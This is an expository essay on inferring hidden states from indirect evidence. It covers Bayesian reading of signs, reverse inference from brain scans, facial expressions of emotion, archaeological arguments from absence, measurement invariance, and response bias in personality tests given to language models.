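Partial identification still needs some limit on how badly people plan. If the sign-reversed pair is allowed, the range of possible rewards includes every reward and its opposite, so no decision that depends on what the person wants is the same across the whole range. But the limit can be quite weak. Without specifying people's biases, we can assume that they usually do not act against their own wishes, which is enough to rule out the explanation that a colleague drinks coffee every day because they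 hate it.

### Testing an inference under other assumptions

Someone who has inferred a hidden state can check how much the conclusion depends on assumptions:

1. Write down the conclusion and the decision that depends on it. For example, an office manager thinks that a colleague who walks left every morning wants coffee, and is deciding whether to move the coffee machine nearer to the colleague's desk.
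2. List rival explanations that change a different part of the model. The colleague may want coffee, may want the printer but set off left out of habit, or may wrongly believe that the right-hand door is locked.
3. Work out what each rival predicts for all the data of this kind that anyone could collect. If two rivals always predict the same thing, stop collecting that data. If they differ, simulate a realistic amount of data from each and check whether the method can tell them apart.
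4. Look for a situation in which the rivals predict different behaviour. The manager could watch where the walk ends, prop the right-hand door open, or ask.
5. Make the decision separately under each rival that survives. If the answer is the same every time, the manager can act without knowing which is true. If it changes, the manager should state the assumption that the decision rests on, and prefer an action that is easy to undo.

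## Weighing a sign, or the absence of one

An observer can consider all the right explanations and still make too much of a single sign. Angry people often scowl, but how likely a scowling person is to be angry also depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry and on how common anger is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person is angry 5 per cent of the time, and scowls with probability 0.3 when angry and 0.1 otherwise. In 1,000 moments, the person is angry in 50 and scowls in 15 of those. They also scowl in 95 of the 950 moments when they are not angry. Only 15 of the 110 scowls occur when the person is angry, so a scowl raises the probability of anger from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. The absence of a scowl is even weaker evidence. The person is angry in 35 of the 890 moments without one, so the probability falls only to about 4 per cent.

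A sign's *reliability* is how often it appears when the state is present, and its *specificity* is how rarely it appears when the state is absent. When the state is rare, specificity matters most to an observer who sees the sign. If this person scowled every time they were angry, a scowl would still raise the probability of anger to only 34 per cent, because the 95 scowls with other causes would remain. If they scowled in 30 per cent of angry moments but only 1 per cent of other moments, a scowl would raise the probability to 61 per cent.

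The absence of a scowl is strong evidence against anger only if the person reliably scowls when angry. If they always do, a face without a scowl rules anger out. If they scowl in 30 per cent of angry moments and never at other times, the probability of anger when they aren't scowling is still nearly 4 per cent.

The circumstances also matter. If somebody has just insulted the person, and the observer already puts the probability of anger at 50 per cent, the same scowl raises it to 75 per cent.

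### Reverse inference from brain activity

Neuroscientists often give volunteers a task that involves a known mental process, such as reading, and use a scanner to find which brain areas become active. *Reverse inference* goes from activity in an area to the mental process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of such reasoning. In one study, researchers found more activity in the striatum, an area associated with reward, when rat pups were suckling than when the researchers gave cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. In his slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack quotes a similar claim about voters who disliked the American politician John Edwards. Activity in an area called the insula supposedly showed that his picture disgusted them.

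These conclusions would follow with certainty only if the area were active when, and only when, the process was taking place. Since most areas take part in several processes, Poldrack treated the question as one of probability. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers, and asked how strongly activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, indicates that someone is processing language. He counted the comparisons that found activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in this area:

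| | Language studied | Language not studied |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19.1 per cent of the language comparisons and 8.5 per cent of the others. The ratio of these figures, 2.3, is the likelihood ratio, or *Bayes factor*, for language. If the probability of language processing was 0.5 beforehand, activity raises it to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, and one above 10 is strong. Inactivity is even weaker evidence, lowering the probability only from 0.5 to 0.47.

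A prior of 0.5 is also generous. As Poldrack points out, researchers tend to use reverse inference when they did not design the task to involve the process in question, so its prior probability is often low. With a prior of 0.1, activity in Broca's area would raise the probability of language processing to only 0.20.

Activity in a larger area gave weaker evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. In one widely used brain atlas, the region that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so an inference from "activity in Broca's area" is likely to be weak.

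These figures come from a database that sorted experiments into broad categories such as language, memory and attention, while psychologists usually want to identify something narrower, such as retrieving the sound of a word. The counts also depend on what researchers have chosen to study. If music activates this area and researchers ran many more experiments on music, the 8.5 per cent figure would rise without any change in how brains work.

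Poldrack wanted researchers to keep using reverse inference, which can suggest hypotheses for later experiments and becomes stronger when other evidence points the same way. Joshua Greene and colleagues used brain activity to argue that "personal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, engage emotion more than impersonal ones. They also found that in personal dilemmas people took longer to call the act appropriate than inappropriate, which they took as a sign of emotional conflict. In impersonal dilemmas the pattern was reversed. Two signs with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 each would together raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.84, but only if they are independent given the mental state.

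### Decoding patterns of activity

Researchers have obtained much stronger evidence from brain scans by using the whole pattern of activity at once. In *decoding*, they scan people under labelled conditions, such as painful and painless heat, and train a program to give a weight to each of thousands of small volumes of brain, called voxels. The program adds up the weighted activity to predict the condition, so it can combine weak evidence from many voxels into strong evidence. The researchers then test it on scans that were not used in training.

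Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* reviews several such studies. In one, a program distinguished painful from painless heat with 93 per cent sensitivity and specificity. It therefore classified 93 per cent of painful cases and 7 per cent of painless ones as painful, a likelihood ratio of about 13. Another program used activity in the visual cortex to tell which of two overlapping patterns of stripes a person was attending to, and was right nearly 80 per cent of the time. Results for less immediate states can be much weaker. Four seconds before people were aware of deciding whether to add or subtract, a program predicted their choice correctly 59 per cent of the time. If it was equally accurate for both choices, the likelihood ratio was only 1.4.

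The philosophers Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan argue that decoding offers a new solution to the problem of reverse inference. A researcher no longer has to assume that an area has one function, because the experiment itself measures how well the patterns separate the two conditions. Weiskopf replies that this confuses *predictive* reverse inference, which uses brain activity only as an indicator that a mental process is taking place, with *functional* reverse inference, which also requires that the activity carries out the process. Decoding is very useful for prediction, but it does not establish function.

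A program that identifies mental tasks from brain activity may use any difference between them. If people press different buttons for two tasks, the program can separate the tasks by activity in the motor cortex that has nothing to do with the thinking. It can also give a large weight to an area that contains no information about the condition. Suppose one area carries a useful signal mixed with noise, and a second area carries only the same noise. The program can recover the signal by subtracting the second area's activity from the first's, so it gives the second area a large weight.

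The weights can also be unstable. In one study that Weiskopf cites, the settings with the best accuracy, about 72 per cent, produced weight maps that bore no resemblance to each other when the researchers repeated the analysis. Other settings made the maps moderately similar, with a correlation of 0.5, but accuracy fell to 50 per cent. A researcher who wants to know which areas matter may therefore have to accept worse predictions.

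Decoding also leaves the problem that one brain area can have several functions. One program, trained to distinguish leftward from rightward eye movements using activity in part of the parietal lobe, was correct about 70 per cent of the time. When researchers applied the same program to people doing arithmetic, treating addition as "right" and subtraction as "left", it correctly classified 61 per cent of additions and 49 per cent of subtractions. Activity that the program classifies as "rightward" could therefore indicate an eye movement, an addition, or some more general operation that both involve.

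Weiskopf's argument is convincing about function, but it matters less to a doctor who only wants to know whether an unresponsive patient is in pain. The more serious limit for the doctor is that a likelihood ratio holds only for the alternatives the researchers compared. A program trained to distinguish painful from painless heat may be 93 per cent accurate, but to use it on a patient who may be frightened instead, the doctor would also need to know how often fear produces the same pattern.

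### The dispute over faces

According to the *basic emotion* view, certain emotions have evolved their own facial expressions, such as a scowl for anger and a smile for happiness. Its supporters allow for variation, but think each expression is reliable and specific enough for an observer to infer the emotion with confidence. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues with differing theoretical views reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They concluded that people do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people also express the same emotion in many other ways, and make the same face in different emotional states. Someone who scowls may only be concentrating. Barrett and her colleagues therefore advised against inferring how a person feels from facial movements alone.

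Barrett later worked on *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), a study of 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Volunteers rated the emotions in each written scenario without seeing the photograph, and trained coders recorded the actors' facial movements. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Other volunteers judged the faces with and without the scenarios, and the emotions they saw in a face varied with the context.

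The study shows how skilled actors portray emotions, and people who feel those emotions may look different. But actors have good reason to make an emotion recognisable, so it is notable that they did not rely on the standard expressions.

Le Mau and colleagues counted an expression as highly reliable if it appeared in more than 70 per cent of cases of an emotion. Even that level of reliability would not support a confident inference about a rare state. In the earlier example, if the person scowled 70 per cent of the time when angry and still 10 per cent of the time otherwise, a scowl would raise the probability of anger to only 27 per cent.

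Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of many studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They carried out three meta-analyses:

- For studies that looked for the full predicted expression, using a standard system for coding facial muscle movements, the average effect size for co-occurrence with the emotion was 0.13.
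- When they included partial expressions and other coding systems, it rose to 0.23.
- The average correlation between the intensity of the emotion people reported and the intensity of the predicted expression was 0.30.

The association was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied between samples. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

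Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association was stronger than the effects social psychologists typically find, by a factor of up to 1.5, and stronger than 76 per cent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. They also argued that Durán and Fernández-Dols had understated the association by leaving out some relevant studies, including studies that compared the same person at different times and studies of amusement, which the main analysis of happiness did not count.

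Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "reliably". An association can be reliable in that researchers keep finding it, even if the expression is often missing when the emotion is present. Witkower and colleagues make a good case that the association is real and, by the standards of their field, large. But effects in social psychology are usually small, so a large effect by that standard does not show that an observer can tell what a particular person feels from their face.

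A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in emotion account for 9 per cent of the variance in expression (0.30² = 0.09). If emotion and expression both follow bell curves, an observer who sees a stronger expression than average and guesses that the emotion is also stronger than average will be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

The same correlation can be very informative about groups. Suppose one audience enjoys a film so much more than another that its average member is happier than 84 per cent of the other audience (a difference of one standard deviation). If you pick one person at random from each audience, the one from the happier audience will smile more only about 58 per cent of the time. If you pick 100 from each, the average smile will be stronger in the happier group about 98 per cent of the time, because differences between individuals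 largely cancel out. A film studio could therefore reasonably use faces to compare the two audiences, but a manager who used them to decide which employee was unhappy would make many mistakes.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites the limited reliability and lack of specificity of such systems, and notes that expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person. Under the preamble, software that detects a smile or a frown counts as emotion recognition only if it uses the expression to infer an emotion.

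### Minimum necessary competence

Archaeologists who study how ancient people thought have no faces or brain scans to work from, and most of what those people did left no trace. A stone-tipped spear shows that its maker could do at least what making it requires, such as planning several steps ahead. But the maker's most demanding thinking may have gone into telling stories, settling quarrels or tracking animals. Archaeologists call this the problem of *minimum necessary competence*, because what people made sets only a lower limit on their abilities, which may have been far higher.

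Even the lower limit on a maker's abilities depends on a theory of what making the object requires. Some archaeologists have linked the invention of the bow to particular systems of memory. Others think that people could produce some apparently sophisticated objects by following simple rules. The two groups can therefore disagree about the minimum abilities needed to make the same object.

The problem is most serious when archaeologists find nothing. Many researchers have dated the origin of modern human thought or language to the period when art and ornaments became common, roughly 70,000 to 50,000 years ago. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) objects that this often depends on the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Even if sophisticated art implies a sophisticated mind, people without such art could still have had such minds.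 The archaeologist Steven Mithen had defended the inference by calling it "intuitively unlikely" that people would express symbols in perishable materials without also using bone and stone, an intuition that Stibbard-Hawkes tested on living people.

### What three groups of foragers would leave behind

The study covers 256 kinds of artefact from three African peoples who lived mainly by hunting and gathering: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana. Anthropologists recorded the artefacts, mostly in the twentieth century. All three peoples have complex languages, myths, rituals and music. Nobody doubts that they think like other modern humans, so a method that classed them as cognitively primitive would be wrong.

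Stibbard-Hawkes broke the artefacts down into 362 components and classified each material by whether it would normally last. He counted wood, bark, leaves, fur and most other plant and animal products as perishable, and stone, bone, metal, plastic and shell as lasting. Horn was borderline because its outer sheath decays, but he counted it as lasting to avoid exaggerating the losses.

He then marked an artefact as symbolic if it was decorated, served as jewellery or a musical instrument, or had some other feature without a practical use. He applied the label broadly, even to toys, although many toys help children learn practical skills. The label covers only what a stranger could recognise as symbolic. If an undecorated arrow meant a great deal to its owner, an archaeologist would have no way of knowing.

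Across the whole collection, about a third of artefacts had at least one lasting component. Most of these contained metal, glass or plastic obtained through trade, which ancient foragers did not have. For artefacts without traded materials, these are the estimated shares with a component likely to last:

| People | Kinds of artefact recorded | Untraded artefacts likely to last | Untraded symbolic artefacts likely to last |
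|---|---|---|---|
| Mbuti | 97 | 8% | 6% |
| Hadza | 90 | 17% | 13% |
| G//ana | 69 | 24% | 34% |

The last figure is quite uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 11 to 56 per cent. Only seven kinds of symbolic artefact in the collection had lasting components and no traded materials. One was a G//ana dancing rattle with bits of eggshell that an archaeologist would probably not recognise as worked by people. Five were made with beads, mostly of ostrich eggshell. The seventh was a Mbuti ritual horn. A settlement typically has just one, and it is often made of wood instead. The other symbolic artefacts made without traded materials, such as the Mbuti's decorated bark cloth and the unfired clay dolls that Hadza children make, would normally disappear.

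The Mbuti, then, would probably fail some published criteria for modern thought, and so would the Hadza and the G//ana without their beads. People with modern minds don't inevitably make beads, either. Making them from eggshell takes several steps and five separate tools, and the Hadza no longer do it, though they once did. People can also make beads from seeds and twigs, which rot.

An artefact's purpose also affects whether it lasts. Among untraded artefacts, clothing had a 1 or 2 per cent chance of containing a lasting component, while tools for making other things had a 17 to 41 per cent chance. Tools for butchery and food preparation appear in the archaeological record long before ornaments. Some of that gap could arise because people make such tools from harder materials.

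The study clearly shows that modern people need not leave much lasting symbolic evidence, but it is less informative about how often they would leave none. Stibbard-Hawkes counted kinds of artefact, not the number of each that people made, and a group whose only lasting ornaments were eggshell beads could still leave plenty of evidence if it made thousands of them. The records also cover at most 80 years, while archaeological sites can span millennia, and modern humans may always return to making lasting symbols given enough time. Stibbard-Hawkes responds by pointing to Australia and the nearby islands, where modern humans have lived for at least 50,000 years but well-preserved early symbolic evidence is scarce compared with Europe. He concedes that recent finds of ochre and transported shells weaken this example.

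### When absence counts as evidence

Twenty-one commentaries accompanied the article. Most supported it, but several defended reasoning from absence. Irurtzun (2025), in *Negative priors and inferences from absence of evidence*, argued that such inferences can be sound. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gave the example of *hafting*, fixing a stone head to a handle. He argued that the lack of evidence for hafting among *Homo heidelbergensis*, a human species that lived several hundred thousand years ago, is good evidence that they did not regularly make hafted tools, and also suggests that they were unable to.

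In a reply, *Hominin cognition* (2025), Stibbard-Hawkes accepts that absence can count when two conditions hold. People who made the thing must have been likely to use enough lasting material to leave a trace, and people who were able to make it must have been likely to do so. Archaeologists must also have looked in the right places. Suppose that people who lacked an ability would never leave the trace. The likelihood ratio in favour of their lacking it, when archaeologists find nothing, is then

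P(no trace found | no ability) / P(no trace found | ability) = 1 / (1 − m × s × f)

Here m is the probability that people with the ability would have made the thing, s is the probability that some of it would have survived, and f is the probability that archaeologists would have found and recognised what survived. If all three are 0.9, the ratio is 3.7. If s falls to 0.1, the ratio is 1.1, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that the ability was absent. For the ratio to reach 10, the product of all three must be at least 0.9.

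This explains why absence is informative for some things and not others. Metalworking leaves durable remains, so their absence lets archaeologists be confident that people did not work metal during the last ice age. Early humans may well have needed slings for carrying babies, but slings are usually made of soft, perishable material. Stibbard-Hawkes therefore regards the lack of evidence for soft containers before 50,000 years ago as meaningless.

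Digging at more sites can make up for poor survival. Suppose that each of 30 sites independently has a 10 per cent chance of yielding a hafted tool if the local people made them. The chance of finding no hafted tools at any of them is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Finding none would therefore support Sterelny's claim that the people did not regularly make hafted tools, with a likelihood ratio of about 24.

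The absence of hafted tools is much weaker evidence that these people were unable to make them than that they did not make them. If people with the ability had only a 60 per cent chance of inventing hafting and keeping it, the likelihood ratio is about 2.4. Even if archaeologists dug up every site on Earth, the ratio could not exceed 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, because some people with the ability would never have made the tools.

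The dispute about hafting is therefore mainly about m. Sterelny thinks m is high, because anyone able to make hafted tools would have had a strong incentive to use them. Stibbard-Hawkes thinks hindsight makes it easy to overestimate, since an inventor has to realise that attaching a stone to a stick is possible and worth doing. He cites a review that found five cases of modern human groups losing the ability to make fire and not reinventing it. These cases show that m can be well below 1 even for a very useful technology, but nobody has a good way to estimate how low it was for hafting over hundreds of thousands of years.

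When the likelihood ratio is this modest, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting assumption. With a ratio of 2.4, someone who began with a 0.8 probability that *Homo heidelbergensis* lacked the ability would end at about 0.9, while someone who began at 0.2 would end below 0.4. Irurtzun argues that researchers should start from the hypothesis that a species lacks a capacity until there is evidence for it. Stibbard-Hawkes proposes the opposite default for all members of the genus *Homo*, because later finds have repeatedly shown that earlier humans were more capable than archaeologists had assumed. He thinks it more likely that these species did not all have minds like ours, but he wants researchers to have to argue against the hypothesis that they did.

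Neither default adds any evidence. *Beyond the binary* (Liu and Stout, 2025) recommends abandoning the division into "modern" and "premodern" and combining several kinds of evidence probabilistically. Skulls and ancient DNA might help, because they do not depend on which tools people happened to invent. But if the kinds of evidence are related, researchers cannot simply multiply their likelihood ratios. Brain size and toolkit complexity both increased over human evolution, and archaeologists still disagree about whether one caused the other.

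## Checking that a test measures the same thing in different respondents

If an archaeologist ranked living forager groups by the share of their untraded symbolic artefacts that would last, the G//ana would come far above the Mbuti, but only because the G//ana make beads from eggshell, which lasts, while the Mbuti decorate bark cloth, which rots. Because the same state of mind leaves different traces in the two groups, the ranking would not measure a difference in their minds.

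Psychologists run the same risk when they give one questionnaire to people in two countries, to the young and the old, or to people and machines. The condition they need is *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take their definition from the psychometrician William Meredith:

P(score ≤ x | hidden state, group) = P(score ≤ x | hidden state)

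This has to hold for every score x, every hidden state and every group. People with the same hidden state then have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The groups can still have different average scores, but only because some hidden states are more common in one group than in another.

### What goes wrong without invariance

The one-factor model makes the possible failures easy to see, once each item has a starting level:

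Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢη + eᵢ

Here αᵢ, the *intercept*, is the average answer to item i among people whose hidden state η is 0. Suppose η is extraversion and the item is "I start conversations with strangers", rated from 1 to 5. In one country the average answer at each level of extraversion is 3 + 0.8η. In another, where people consider it rude to talk to strangers, it is 2.4 + 0.8η. Equally extraverted people from the two countries will differ by 0.6 points on average, and a researcher who assumes equal intercepts will conclude that they are 0.75 units apart in extraversion (0.6/0.8). An item about parties could distort a comparison of 25-year-olds with 75-year-olds in the same way, since older people may go to fewer parties for reasons unrelated to extraversion.

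Unequal loadings cause an error that varies with η. If both intercepts are 3 but the loadings are 0.8 and 0.4, someone with η = 1 answers 3.8 on average in the first country and 3.4 in the second. Someone with η = −1 answers 2.2 on average in the first and 2.6 in the second. The item makes outgoing people in the second country look less outgoing than they are, and shy people look less shy.

Researchers usually test a series of increasingly demanding conditions. The weaker ones permit fewer comparisons, as *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* explains:

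- *Configural* invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in each group.
- *Metric* invariance adds equal loadings, which lets researchers compare how strongly the trait correlates with other things.
- *Scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts, which lets them compare average scores.
- *Strict* invariance adds equal amounts of noise in each item.

### How much invariance a comparison needs

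*Bringing back psychological empowerment in empowerment-oriented leadership* reports these tests for a leadership questionnaire given in Germany and the United States. Each test adds a constraint to the model and checks how much worse the model fits, using an index on which 1 is perfect. By a common rule, researchers reject a constraint that lowers the index by more than 0.01. The configural model scored 0.95, and the further constraints had these effects:

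| Added constraint | Change in fit index | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | −0.002 | Accepted |
| Equal intercepts | −0.010 | Accepted, borderline |
| Equal noise | −0.024 | Rejected |

Given these results, researchers can compare correlations between the countries with some confidence, and average scores with less. But the conclusion depends on the rule used. A standard significance test for equal loadings on the same data gives p = 0.002, so researchers relying on it would have rejected even metric invariance. With large samples, such tests can detect differences too small to matter.

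Failing the strict test is often harmless. *Mental Health and Subjective Vitality in Arabic-Speaking North Africa* reports a well-being questionnaire that did not meet the strict condition across nationalities, and argues that comparing averages does not require it. The algebra supports this, because people with a given η have an average answer of αᵢ + λᵢη, which does not depend on the amount of noise.

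*Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan) shows that comparing people from different groups by their total scores requires more than equal loadings and intercepts. The groups must also have the same average trait level and equally reliable scores. Suppose the groups average 3.0 and 3.5 on a test with a reliability of 0.8, and one person from each scores 4.0. The best estimate for the person from the first group is 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 3.8, and for the other it is 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.9. The group average acts as a prior, as the share of tired days did in the curt email example.

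Some critics object to far more than the strict condition. *The Mismeasure of Culture* argues that invariance standards are rarely appropriate for comparing cultures, because they grew out of a concern for fairness when institutions select individuals. Other critics say a society's values are formative variables, like socioeconomic status. If a score is just a total of chosen opinions, there is no reason to expect its items to have the same loadings everywhere. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of these critics' key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong.

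The critics are right that a comparison can still be useful after a failed test, because a researcher can work out how much the failure would change the conclusion. In the example about strangers, the difference in intercepts would explain all of a 0.6-point gap between the countries, but only a third of a 1.8-point gap. To calculate this, the researcher has to know which items behave differently and by how much, which is hard to establish when the groups have little in common.

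### Personality tests for language models

Language models differ from people far more than Germans differ from Americans, yet researchers have given them questionnaires on personality, morality, politics and mental health. The most popular are tests of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sühr and colleagues compare giving these tests to language models with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

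Psychologists chose and calibrated the items by studying how people answer them. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that what a score could mean depends on the respondent. Anxiety in people involves a self that persists over time and a body that threats can harm. Researchers have not established either in language models, so they cannot assume that a model's agreement with "I worry about the future" indicates anxiety.

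A model's average score being close to a human one is also weak evidence that the test measures the same thing in both. In one reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, human averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most such tests include *reversed items*, for which agreement indicates less of the trait, and researchers subtract the answers to these from 6 before averaging. A program that answers 4 to everything therefore gets 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the program's average score is 3, which is within the range of the human averages.

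Invariance can also fail between two language models. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions would raise a model's overall score substantially, but Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say it had raised the model's general intelligence.

### Separating trait from response bias

*Response bias* is a tendency to answer in one direction whatever the question says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use reversed items to separate it from the trait. They model the answer of respondent i to item j as

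xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The midpoint of the scale is m, the respondent's trait is θᵢ, the response bias is bᵢ, and eᵢⱼ is noise. The sign kⱼ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. On a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. With enough items for the noise to average out, a respondent's averages are

forward average = θ + b

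reversed average = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Solving for each gives

θ = m + (forward average − reversed average)/2

b = (forward average + reversed average)/2 − m

Suppose Ruth and Omar take the test, on a scale with a midpoint of 3:

| | Forward average | Reversed average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
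| Ruth | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Omar | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1 |

Ruth agrees that she worries and denies that she keeps her cool, which is consistent. Omar agrees with both statements, so most of his high forward average comes from a tendency to agree. A test with only forward items would give both of them a score of 4.2. More forward items would not help, because they measure only the sum θ + b, and θ and b cannot be separated from the sum alone.

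The same reasoning shows what drives the differences within a large group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reversed averages, and the two correlate negatively. If respondents differ mainly in bias, both averages rise and fall together, and the correlation is positive. The covariance of θ + b with 2m − θ + b is

Var(b) − Var(θ)

because the constant 2m has no effect and the terms that involve both θ and b cancel. If trait and bias are independent, each average has a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b). The correlation is then

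ρ = [Var(b) − Var(θ)] / [Var(b) + Var(θ)]

and the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of −0.6, for example, means that bias accounts for 20 per cent of the variation and the trait for 80 per cent.

### Results for 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 language models, 46 with downloadable weights and 10 proprietary. They asked each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. The ranges below cover the five traits:

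| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forward and reversed averages | +0.61 to +0.81 | −0.69 to −0.82 |
| Share of variation due to response bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |

Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Reversed items often contain a "not", which language models handle unreliably, but leaving out the items with negations hardly changed the results.

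The percentages describe differences between respondents, so they also depend on how much the respondents' traits vary. If every developer trained its models to be equally agreeable, agreeableness would explain none of the variation between models, even if each model was consistently agreeable. Such similarity is probably not the main explanation here, since most of the estimated traits were near the midpoint of the scale, but it may be for larger models. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues found in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* that larger models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, sometimes beyond the usual human range.

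More capable models were less biased, but size alone made little difference. Among the models with downloadable weights, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, size and bias were only weakly correlated (−0.14 to −0.25), and the correlation was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased, with about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

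Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the human answers. Across the personality and risk tests that had both kinds of item, the mean size of the bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for the other models and 0.09 for the averaged human answers. The human figure is a demanding standard because averaging cancels out individual biases in opposite directions. The proprietary models dated from spring 2026 and included GPT-5.4, so more capable models released since may be less biased.

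The cause of the bias is unknown. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, whereas training to please users might be expected to make models agree with everything. Each model's leaning was fairly stable, so it was not just random noise.

### Item balance and apparent reliability

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by whether its items agree with one another. A common measure is *Cronbach's alpha*, which for n items with an average correlation of r̄ is

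α = n r̄ / [1 + (n − 1) r̄]

Values above about 0.8 usually count as good. But a shared bias can make items agree just as a shared trait can. Suppose that in one group the trait has a variance of 0.1, bias 0.5 and the noise in each item 0.4. Two forward items then correlate at 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. After the researcher has rescored the reversed items, a forward and a reversed item correlate at 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, because rescoring changes the sign of the bias. In another group, the variances of trait and bias are the other way round, so these correlations are 0.6 and 0.4. A ten-item test would have these values of alpha:

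| | Mostly bias | Mostly trait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten forward items | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Five forward, five reversed | 0.32 | 0.91 |

An all-forward test looks excellent in both groups, and only the balanced test reveals the difference.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments: the five personality scales and 24 measures of attitudes to risk. For language models, the correlation between an instrument's share of reversed items and its apparent reliability (the average correlation between its items) was −0.95. In the models' answers, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, while the average correlation between items was about zero on balanced ones. For people, the correlation between reversed items and reliability was much weaker (−0.41), and balanced instruments remained reliable.

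Anyone who chooses the items can therefore change a biased respondent's profile. Omar scores 4.2 for neuroticism on the forward items alone and 2.2 on the reversed items alone, so he could look very anxious or rather calm, depending on which items the test includes.

Decision tasks have this problem too. Some of the risk measures were choices between lotteries, where a model may favour option B whatever it contains. The equivalent of a reversed questionnaire item is a problem in which the risky lottery is option A. In an experiment on moral dilemmas described by Lin, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences.

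### Studies that found reliable profiles

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested 18 models, asking each to answer in character with short descriptions such as "I like to remodel homes". Combining 50 descriptions with five sets of instructions and five answer formats gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. For the best models, scores on the 300-item inventory correlated at 0.90 on average with scores for the same traits on a shorter test. Models not trained to follow instructions showed almost no such agreement. Telling a model to be extremely talkative, for example, also changed its scores as intended and affected the social media posts it wrote.

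Response bias cannot easily explain these results, because the longer inventory has nearly as many reversed items as forward ones. But the variation was between characters played by one model, whereas Meyer and colleagues studied variation between models playing no particular character. If an actor can consistently play both a shy person and an outgoing one, we can't infer from this which one the actor resembles. The study is good evidence that capable models can portray a personality coherently, but not much evidence about whether they have one by default.

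Other favourable results are weaker. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that four older models generally met the usual standards of validity on a survey about product recommendations. All 13 items were worded positively, so a model that agreed with everything would appear to have a coherent attitude. Each model also saw its earlier answers, the first of which was chosen at random. A model that only kept its answers consistent with that first one would have produced related answers.

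*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) is harder to dismiss. It reports alpha values from 0.75 to 0.89 for Big Five scores, which were also very stable across repeated runs. It used the BFI-2, which has equal numbers of forward and reversed items, so a uniform bias could not produce those alpha values. The stability is less informative, since a model that answers 4 to every item is also perfectly stable. The results conflict with those of Meyer and colleagues, possibly because the two studies tested different models.

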